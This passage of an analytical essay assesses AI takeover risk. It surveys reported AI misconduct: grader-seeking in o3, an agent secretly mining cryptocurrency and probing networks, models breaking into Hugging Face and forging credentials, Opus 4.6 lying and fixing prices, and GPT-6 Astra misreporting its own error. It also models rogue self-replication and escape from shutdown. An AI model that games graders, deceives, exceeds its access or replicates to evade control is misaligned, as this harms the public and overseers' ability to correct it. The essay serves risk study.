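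The result has limits. o3 is an old model, released by OpenAI in April 2025, and the public never used these versions of it. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others, and the team can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one side. There was also no single moment when the model began to think about graders. On tests designed to elicit such thinking, both the versions examined openly thought about graders in about 30% of transcripts. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model saw a note that a grader was rewarding even ones and ignored the request.

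There is similar evidence from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Reward hacking also seems to encourage reward-seeking. In the team's tests, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on software tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

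This supports Cotra's account of the training game, but it remains doubtful that playing that game leads to takeover, because the classic reward-seeker described in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* wants a high reward only on its current task. Another model might please its grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining, and would then have a reason to wait for a chance to take power. The test can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because both do what they think the grader rewards.

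### Taking what nobody offered

Alibaba's researchers reported the clearest case of a model acquiring resources during training. They were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent that could run commands on a computer. During training, the company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The engineers first suspected an ordinary security problem, then matched the alerts to the agent's activity. ROME had probed the internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was part of its tasks or necessary for completing them. The researchers' account attracted wide attention only in March 2026, when somebody posted it on X, according to *Alibaba's AI Model Spontaneously Started Cryptomining and Hacking During Training*.

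Alibaba's report covers the cryptocurrency mining only briefly and doesn't establish what the agent was after. The case looks like a small example of instrumental convergence, because mining turns computing power into money, and both are useful for almost any goal. But pretraining text contains many accounts of intruders who mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, so an agent that was trying out commands could have copied the pattern without any use for the money. To show a goal, researchers would need to see the agent protect the income, spend it, or start again by another route after they stopped it.

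OpenAI's models did more serious harm in 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was the main driver. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, including one that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses by itself. In a separate test, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

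OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have reinforced the behaviour. During one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. The theory of reward-seeking predicts this, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the agents learned to break through obstacles because doing so tends to get tasks done. Under either explanation, a model that wasn't trying to take over attacked a real company to finish an exercise. An AI attempting a takeover would need the same skills, and would look for administrator credentials early on.

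In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. Cotra also says no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. The o3 results make this a practical worry, since a reward-seeking model would try to give the graders the answers they wanted.

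### Running a shop

Running a shop is much simpler than running a power grid, but both require keeping records for months, dealing with unreliable suppliers and noticing when money is running out. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, measures how well an AI agent does these things in a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash.

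Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee kept leaving its account, tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Later models were steadier. In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who cheat. Starting with $500, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, roughly an eighth of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn.

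Opus 4.6 made some of its profit dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it showed signs of knowing that the business was simulated, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers. But it suggests that a model will readily use deception and price-fixing when it is told that only the result matters.

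In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small self-service one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in spring 2025. The model lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. By December 2025, newer Claude models were running shops in three cities and rarely had a week with a loss. They had better tools for tracking costs and an AI "chief executive" to supervise them.

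The newer shopkeepers were still gullible. An employee almost got one to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, a kind of contract American law has banned since 1958. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

By January 2026, models were already making a profit running simulated vending machines, and Anthropic's shops had largely stopped losing money in December 2025. Cotra's claim that January that the best AI model couldn't run a profitable vending machine was therefore too general, though it was fairer for a machine surrounded by people trying to trick it. By November 2026, users were asking models to do more than run shops. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude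 Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other tests. The request shows that expectations have changed, but not that the model can do this reliably.

Gullibility matters a great deal for takeover, because an AI trying to hold power would face many people with stronger reasons to trick it than the shops' customers had. The shops also depended on people for every physical task. Claude chose the products and prices, and someone from Andon Labs carried the boxes and filled the fridge. Cotra and Lee discussed a similar arrangement, in which AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work.

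### Building factories in a game

Factorio is a computer game in which the player mines ore and builds power stations, conveyor belts and assembly lines, each needed for the next. *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), by Jack Hopkins, Mart Bakler and Akbir Khan, uses it to test AI agents. The agent can't see the screen. It writes a short program, reads the result or the error message, and writes another.

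The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed seven of 24 set tasks with a fixed stock of parts. In an open game with no fixed target, it learned to mine faster with electric drills but failed to automate production of electronic circuits, which combine iron with copper wire. Models often put machines in the wrong place or kept repeating a command that had failed.

The score comes from a 2024 model and shouldn't be taken as a limit on today's models, which write far better programs and recover better from errors. The game is also easier than real industry because its machines never wear out, every recipe is known and exact, and a part that fits once always fits. A perfect score would show that an AI can lay out a production line, but not that it can keep the line running, which is the part of the problem Lee thinks will take longest.

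### Sharing a lake, fighting over a computer

An AI that ran the world through many copies would also have to stop them from using up shared resources. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested something like this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

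If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain, the stock grows back to 100, and they can fish indefinitely. If each takes 12, only 40 remain and the stock recovers to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which recover to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake. Overshooting the sustainable catch by just 20% therefore destroys the fishery in three months.

Most of the 15 models failed, and even the best kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. They failed mainly because they didn't work out how their catch would later affect the group. They did better when the researchers had them consider what would happen if everybody took the same amount. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the calculation is easy for current ones. But the study shows that a group of agents can ruin its own surroundings even when none of them has that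 goal, which makes the 2022 commenter's comparison with a plague slightly more plausible.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of much newer models. It found that agents work well with other agents when they can treat them as tools, giving clear instructions and getting a clear result, but have trouble when the others are equals with their own goals. A Chinese-language summary, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), gives many of the details.

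In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but this overstates its efficiency because about half of its finds were in parts of the software that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the parts both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, however, so cooperation led the agents to look in different places.

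The agents had more difficulty when one's task depended on another's. Adding agents didn't always speed up this work, and groups sometimes avoided conflict by splitting it into pieces so separate that they hardly cooperated. The agents were also poor at pooling information. When each held part of what was needed for a decision, even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. The agents ignored correct objections when made more sceptical and were easier to manipulate when made more open. An AI would need copies that pool information better than these agents did if it hoped to solve Hayek's problem by having local copies share what they know.

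The experiments give mixed evidence on whether copies would take the same side. When agents competed on price, they drifted into charging high prices together, even without talking to each other, because each could read the others' public signals. Coordination like this would make a revolt by many copies hard to detect. But when Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals, they locked each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs, often before finding out what the conflict was about. More capable agents made the conflict worse because they could do this faster. Similar training evidently doesn't make agents allies if they have different jobs, and after a takeover the copies would have many different jobs.

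### Thousands of agents on one problem

Teams do much better when every member wants the same result and a computer can check it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, roughly a century of continuous work for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if he is right and less of the idea came from the agents, thousands of them still worked on one problem for days and solved it.

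Anthropic has described its own experiment in more detail. It started from *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), a project in which dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof took 11 days, 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A platform built for the project fixed this by charting which statements were still unproved. A researcher also gave the agents some direction.

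*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt without the platform or the researcher. One lead agent and 999 helpers had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes for each other. They reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and a seventh of the length. The harness, the software around the agents, sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left but no advice about the mathematics.

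The second attempt used about 2 billion tokens, or 2 million per agent. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's models produced nearly 10,000 times as many tokens every day in 2025, so computing power isn't the obstacle to a team of this size. Karnofsky's scenario requires large numbers of copies to work together, and this experiment removes much of the doubt that they can, at least when they share an aim.

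The agents had a lot of help, though. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to guide the proof, a sketch of the argument, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof. People also built and maintained the equipment. When up to 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic then gave each agent its own machine. None of the agents had internet access, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed their actions. The experiment did not test whether the agents could escape these controls.

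Mistakes also do less harm in mathematics than they would in a takeover. If an agent writes a false proof, the checker rejects it and the team loses a few minutes. In a secret operation, a mistake may alert somebody who can switch the agents off. Suppose such an operation has 500 steps and a serious error at any of them exposes it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of finishing. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 61%. An AI could therefore seem hopeless at long, secret projects until shortly before it became good at them, and its success at checkable work would give little warning.

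### Ordinary work without a checker

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project, analysing data or designing a chart. People mark the results as they would a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had handed it in.

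The mistakes are more informative than the average. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models, not as a result of its own error. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. Both models did better on clearly defined work. Epoch had removed one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

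A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

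That preference would be a serious problem for an AI running an economy without people. Its copies would have to judge each other's repairs, designs and reports, and if they all overrated the same kind of poor work, nobody would correct them. In a chip factory, the mistakes would eventually produce useless chips, but the AI would still have to identify the cause. GPT-6 Astra's experiment shows how a model can mistake a fault in its own work for a fact about the world.

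Scores rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November results, which is a reason not to rely on these weaknesses for long. They also don't measure how far the models are from full automation, since the models may have passed the easier requirements first. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that models can do many things they can't yet do reliably, and that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now but won't last forever. Companies are working hard to close it, because an agent that needs constant checking saves them much less money.

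### Why the present risk looks low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably don't have strong abilities to act in secret, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. The report also argues that safeguards would probably stop much of any remaining harm. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

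METR, where Cotra works, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

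The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

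The shopkeepers, quarrelling agents and Epoch's marked-down reports are all evidence of limited capability, which is a good reason for confidence about a particular model but not about the next one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research were also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such research. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the October review didn't cover.

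## Models and past outbreaks: harm from an agent that grows fast and then fails

The weaknesses found in these experiments give less reassurance about an agent that only has to copy itself, because copying takes far less skill than keeping a chip factory open. The plague that the 2022 commenter feared would be such an agent.

### Filling ten million chips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 copies of an agent are loose, that each runs on one chip, and that their number doubles every two days. If the agent can reach 10 million chips, its copies can multiply 10,000-fold, which takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 27 days. With ten times as many chips, filling them all would take less than a week longer.

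But chips need electricity, cooling and repairs, and a growing population of agents might disrupt the people who provide them. A simple model, also invented for illustration, shows what could happen. Let N be the number of copies and K the number of working chips they can use. Each day,

N changes by rN(1 − N/K)

K changes by gK(1 − K/K₀) − hN

In the first equation, copies multiply at rate r while chips are plentiful and die off when there are more copies than chips. Doubling every two days means r is about 0.35. In the second, K₀ is the 10 million chips that people can keep working when nothing interferes. Each copy puts h chips out of use per day, for example by disrupting the power supply or the technicians' pay. People need working computers and telephones to repair the damage, so repairs slow if K falls very low. When few chips are left, people can increase the number of working chips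 by at most a fraction g per day, which is 5% here.

If h is smaller than g, the population levels off at K₀(1 − h/g). If h is larger than g, chips are damaged faster than they are repaired, no matter how few copies remain, and both chips and copies fall to zero. With g at 5%, this happens when each copy disables more than one chip every 20 days.

| Each copy disables one chip | Peak number of copies | Afterwards |
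|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 million | Stays at 10 million |
| Every 40 days | 8.4 million, around day 35 | Settles at 5 million over several months |
| Every 10 days | 6.3 million, around day 31 | Falls below 1 million around day 55 and keeps shrinking |

As long as the copies multiply faster than people can make repairs, their speed doesn't affect whether the population crashes. Faster copying only brings the peak forward, which gives people less time to respond. People also get little warning, since in the last row of the table 91% of the chips still work a week before the peak.

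A crash in this model wipes out the agents but not humanity. Its effect on people depends on why the chips stopped working. If the agents had only overloaded the data centres, people would lose some services until they cleaned up the machines. If the grid had failed and stayed down, water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries would stop too. The model is also too pessimistic about repairs, which would never fall quite to zero because people can restart a dam or drive a fuel truck without much help from computers. Working chips would slowly return, and any surviving copies of the agents would start to spread again.

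### Reindeer and rabbits

The reindeer of St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, are a well-known case of overshoot. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 there as emergency food for a small station, which it closed soon afterwards. The island had thick beds of lichen and no wolves. The biologist David Klein counted 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and about 6,000 in 1963. By then they had eaten most of the lichen they relied on in winter, and nearly all starved in the severe winter that followed. Klein found 42 alive in 1966. Only one was male, and it probably couldn't breed, so the herd died out.

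Lichen takes decades to grow back, and an AI outbreak would likewise do the most harm where repair is slow. People can reinstall software in hours, but a large power transformer can take years to replace.

Unlike reindeer, a capable agent could foresee a famine, but it might still fail to avoid one. If one copy of the agent holds back, it leaves more chips for the others. The simulated fishing agents emptied their lake because they faced the same problem. An agent that gives little weight to distant rewards would have no reason to hold back even without competing copies.

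Natural selection could also produce restraint without foresight. Around 1980, Roy Anderson and Robert May argued that selection favours the strain that infects the most new hosts before its current host dies or recovers. For example, a strain that infects one new rabbit every two days and kills its host in ten days reaches five rabbits, while a milder strain that infects one every four days and lets its host live for 30 days reaches seven or eight. But the favoured strain may also be quite deadly, so their argument challenged biologists' earlier expectation that parasites would become milder over time because a parasite that kills its host loses its home.

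The milder strain has the advantage only when uninfected rabbits are scarce. Early in an outbreak, while they are plentiful, the deadlier strain multiplies faster because it spreads to new rabbits sooner. An AI outbreak that is still spreading to unused chips would be at this early stage, when selection favours the fastest copier.

Two viruses in Australia's wild rabbits evolved in different ways. Myxoma virus, released in 1950, at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains killed roughly 70–95%, because mosquitoes had longer to pick up the virus from rabbits that died slowly. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which spread through the country from 1995, has stayed very deadly and may have become deadlier. Flies can carry it from carcasses, so the death of a host does less to limit its spread.

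An AI that needs working computers is more like the myxoma virus. But identical copies of a model don't evolve, and selection could make them milder only if they differed in ways they passed on. Selection also requires many separate hosts, some of which survive while others die. If the agents all depended on one connected economy, they might destroy it before restraint evolved.

### Worms and a bad update

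Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Their history gives some idea of how quickly software can spread and how people recover from the damage.

| Event | Computers affected | Speed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Perhaps 6,000, a tenth of the internet | About a day | A few days |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Most within 10 minutes | Mostly within days |
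| WannaCry, 2017 | 230,000 | About 7 hours | Days to weeks |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | 8.5 million | 78 minutes | Nearly all within 10 days |

Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* (2026) counts the Morris worm among the disasters that showed the need for security rules and laws. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, didn't design it to destroy anything, but he misjudged how much it would copy itself. One time in seven, it copied itself onto a computer even if that computer already had it, and the copies piled up until machines stopped working.

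Slammer also slowed its own growth. It doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, but within a few minutes its traffic had clogged the network. It carried no destructive instructions, yet it knocked out thousands of cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Restarting a computer removed the worm, and six months before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used.

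The WannaCry worm encrypted people's files and demanded payment. A researcher stopped most of the damage by registering a web address that the worm checked before it acted. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that infections had been doubling every 1.2 hours. At that rate, the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable machines in another 13 hours if no one had registered the address or patched any computers.

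They don't think it would really have done so. Worms slow down as they run out of uninfected machines, and they expect this one would have slowed a good deal after infecting a third to a half of the machines. That would have given people time to disconnect computers and install fixes. Damage also grows more slowly than the number of infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest costs it less.

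A faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage, with no worm or attacker involved. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the affected computers were crashing every time they started. Technicians had to go to many of them and delete a file by hand. The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The update reached less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of those it reached were in use at airlines, banks and hospitals.

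The outage is good evidence for one part of the overshoot model, that software can do damage much faster than people can repair it. However, the repair crews still had power, telephones and a known fix, and nothing was attacking the machines again while the crews worked. Nobody knows how much longer recovery would take if an agent kept changing its methods or had also disabled the crews' communications.

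### Limits on machines that eat the living world

The most extreme version of the plague is a tiny machine that turns living things into copies of itself, which writers on nanotechnology call "grey goo". Robert Freitas, who had helped design NASA's self-copying lunar factory, worked out its physical limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). He starts with a single machine that copies itself every 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, its descendants would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

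Distance would do little to slow machines that copy themselves. They would need about a month to cover the Earth if they drifted on the wind from one place, but only 40 minutes if they were released at a million places. Scarce materials would slow them more. Existing designs use far more sulphur than living things contain, so collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Plants also grow back, and Freitas estimates that the machines would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter a year to exceed this regrowth. The overshoot model also depends on whether damage outpaces repair.

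Heat is a stronger limit. Freitas assumes that the machines release about 100 million joules for each kilogram they convert. The world has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting it all would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, that is roughly 10¹⁶ watts, or about 6% of the power the Earth receives from the sun, and would warm the planet by about 4°C. Faster machines would release heat at a higher rate and be easier to detect, and machines that finished in a couple of weeks would boil the water in the living matter they were converting.

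On a mailing list in May 2000, Hal Finney objected that the 20-month scenario "just doesn't make sense", because people would detect the machines at some point anyway. Lorrey (2000), *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, quotes the objection in a reply. The objection is fair, because growing slowly to limit heat helps only if the machines can stay hidden until it is too late to stop them. A designer who expected detection would accept some heat in order to grow faster.

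Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every scenario he examined, but the warning could be very short. Airborne machines that run on sunlight and carbon dioxide could go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which current instruments would detect, to blocking all of it in three and a half hours. Better dust monitors might add about ten hours of warning. Defenders would need their equipment in place beforehand. Freitas and Merkle later repeated the conclusion that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

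Freitas also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would have to digest many kinds of living matter and make every part of themselves. Software has a much easier task because it doesn't need to make new chips until it runs out of existing ones.

### How far AI agents have got

METR described a threat model for "rogue replication" in 2024. In it, a model first gets beyond its developer's control through theft, escape or open release. Its copies then earn or steal money, use it to pay for computing, start more copies and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier that would keep such a population small once the agents were capable enough.

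*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on four separate parts of this process: obtaining their own files, obtaining money or computing power, starting copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running outside human control. The tests run in closed environments and, where possible, simulate outside services. In the first round, the best model did well in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. All the models failed identity checks like those banks use.

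AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the best success rate on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at starting copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. These results predate all the leading models of 2026.

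By May 2026, models could hack into computers and copy themselves onto them in a laboratory. Palisade Research told them to do this along a chain of computers that it had deliberately made easy to break into. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. In a simulation, one model made 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers consider this an upper limit, because the agents faced weak defences and already knew which machines to attack.

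Another team built a worm that uses openly available AI models to work out a different attack for each computer it reaches. The team tested it on a network with no internet connection. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies tried the same target again in new ways. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the team's warning that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop it. Defenders would be unlikely to find a web address that halts every copy of such a worm, as they did with WannaCry.

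Small models may soon be able to spread without data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report Anthropic's experiments with cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. One small model got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models this small still make mistakes when combining all the steps, but the larger open model GLM-5.2 can combine them in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman expect that an outbreak of these models would double over days, not hours, and would be hard to shut down.

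The best-documented incidents outside the laboratory in 2026 are break-ins, such as the one at Hugging Face, not outbreaks. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had internet access. One took place in January, and the company found it only after August, when it identified records that an earlier search had missed. It then widened its search to about 481 million records. The January incident shows that a developer can go more than half a year without noticing what its own model did, but none of these incidents shows a model spreading by itself.

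### What would hold an outbreak back

Large models need hardware that is scarce and easy to locate. In the Palisade test, each copy had to transfer a file of about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that it isn't currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 13 H100 processors, 10 million of these chips could run only about 770,000 copies. Most of the chips are in data centres whose owners can cut the power.

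Zhou and Freeman's results weaken this objection but don't remove it. A model that fits on a television box can spread widely, but it is much less capable than a leading model. For now, an outbreak could involve either many weak agents or fewer strong ones in places people can find. But small models have been improving quickly, so this trade-off protects people less each year.

People would probably notice an outbreak before it finished. In the arithmetic above, if they notice when the agents have filled 1% of the chips, they have about 13 days before the rest are full. A worm as fast as Slammer would leave them about a minute. A clever agent might avoid notice by doing no harm until it had spread. Halstead and Righetti point out that attackers can delay a worm's damage this way, although it makes the worm harder to write.

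Noticing the copies is useful only if people can then remove them faster than they multiply. To stop the growth of a population that doubles every two days, people would have to delete about 29% of it every day. That seems achievable for rented servers but very hard for millions of old television boxes whose owners don't know they are infected.

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before an attacker uses them. Import AI suggests that people may need to release agents of their own to hunt hostile ones, like white blood cells. Freitas lists some general advantages of defence. Defenders can prepare in advance, they don't have to spend effort on copying themselves, and disabling a complicated machine is usually easier than building one. But an agent that can delete programs on everybody's computers is itself dangerous. CrowdStrike's defensive product could crash so many computers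 because its customers had given it deep access to them.

The harm from past worms was small compared with that of a world takeover. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1–4 billion and that NotPetya, another 2017 worm, cost about $10 billion. These may be the costliest cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion, roughly 0.1% of the world's yearly output.

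Past worms are an imperfect guide because they could do only what their authors programmed. An agent could study a power company's network and choose the most damaging moment to act. Halstead and Righetti's forecasts concern people who use AI to write ordinary worms. Respondents to their small survey put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 about three times higher if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the most powerful kind of software attack. This fits yieldthought's view that people will cause such harm deliberately before an AI does so on its own.

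### Whether the harm could be permanent

AISI warns that autonomous replication may be especially hard to reverse. The Conficker worm is a small-scale example of how this could happen. It appeared in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later because their owners never cleaned them. An AI outbreak could persist in the same way, and its surviving copies might improve as better open models became available.

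A worldwide failure of power and communications could kill very large numbers of people, especially in cities, where food and clean water come from elsewhere. It would probably not kill everyone, because many farming communities depend much less on the grid. Like the lone AI in Byrnes's scenario, survivors could salvage a planet full of finished goods, and they could do the physical work with their own hands. If the agents died out with the grid, they could no longer stop people from rebuilding, so a crash would be easier to recover from than a lasting takeover.

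The harm would be permanent if the agents started something that continued without them. In the table's crashing case, the copies would do about 360,000 years of work in total before they died out, if each worked at human speed. An agent with the necessary skills might use that time to design a disease, which RAND could not rule out as a cause of extinction. The agent would need to be far more capable than a worm, and it would still need a laboratory and probably people to work in it, but it would not need to know how to run the world afterwards.

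Even without extinction, the damage could long outlast the agents. Four decades after the reindeer on St Matthew Island starved, the lichen there was still much thinner than on a neighbouring island.
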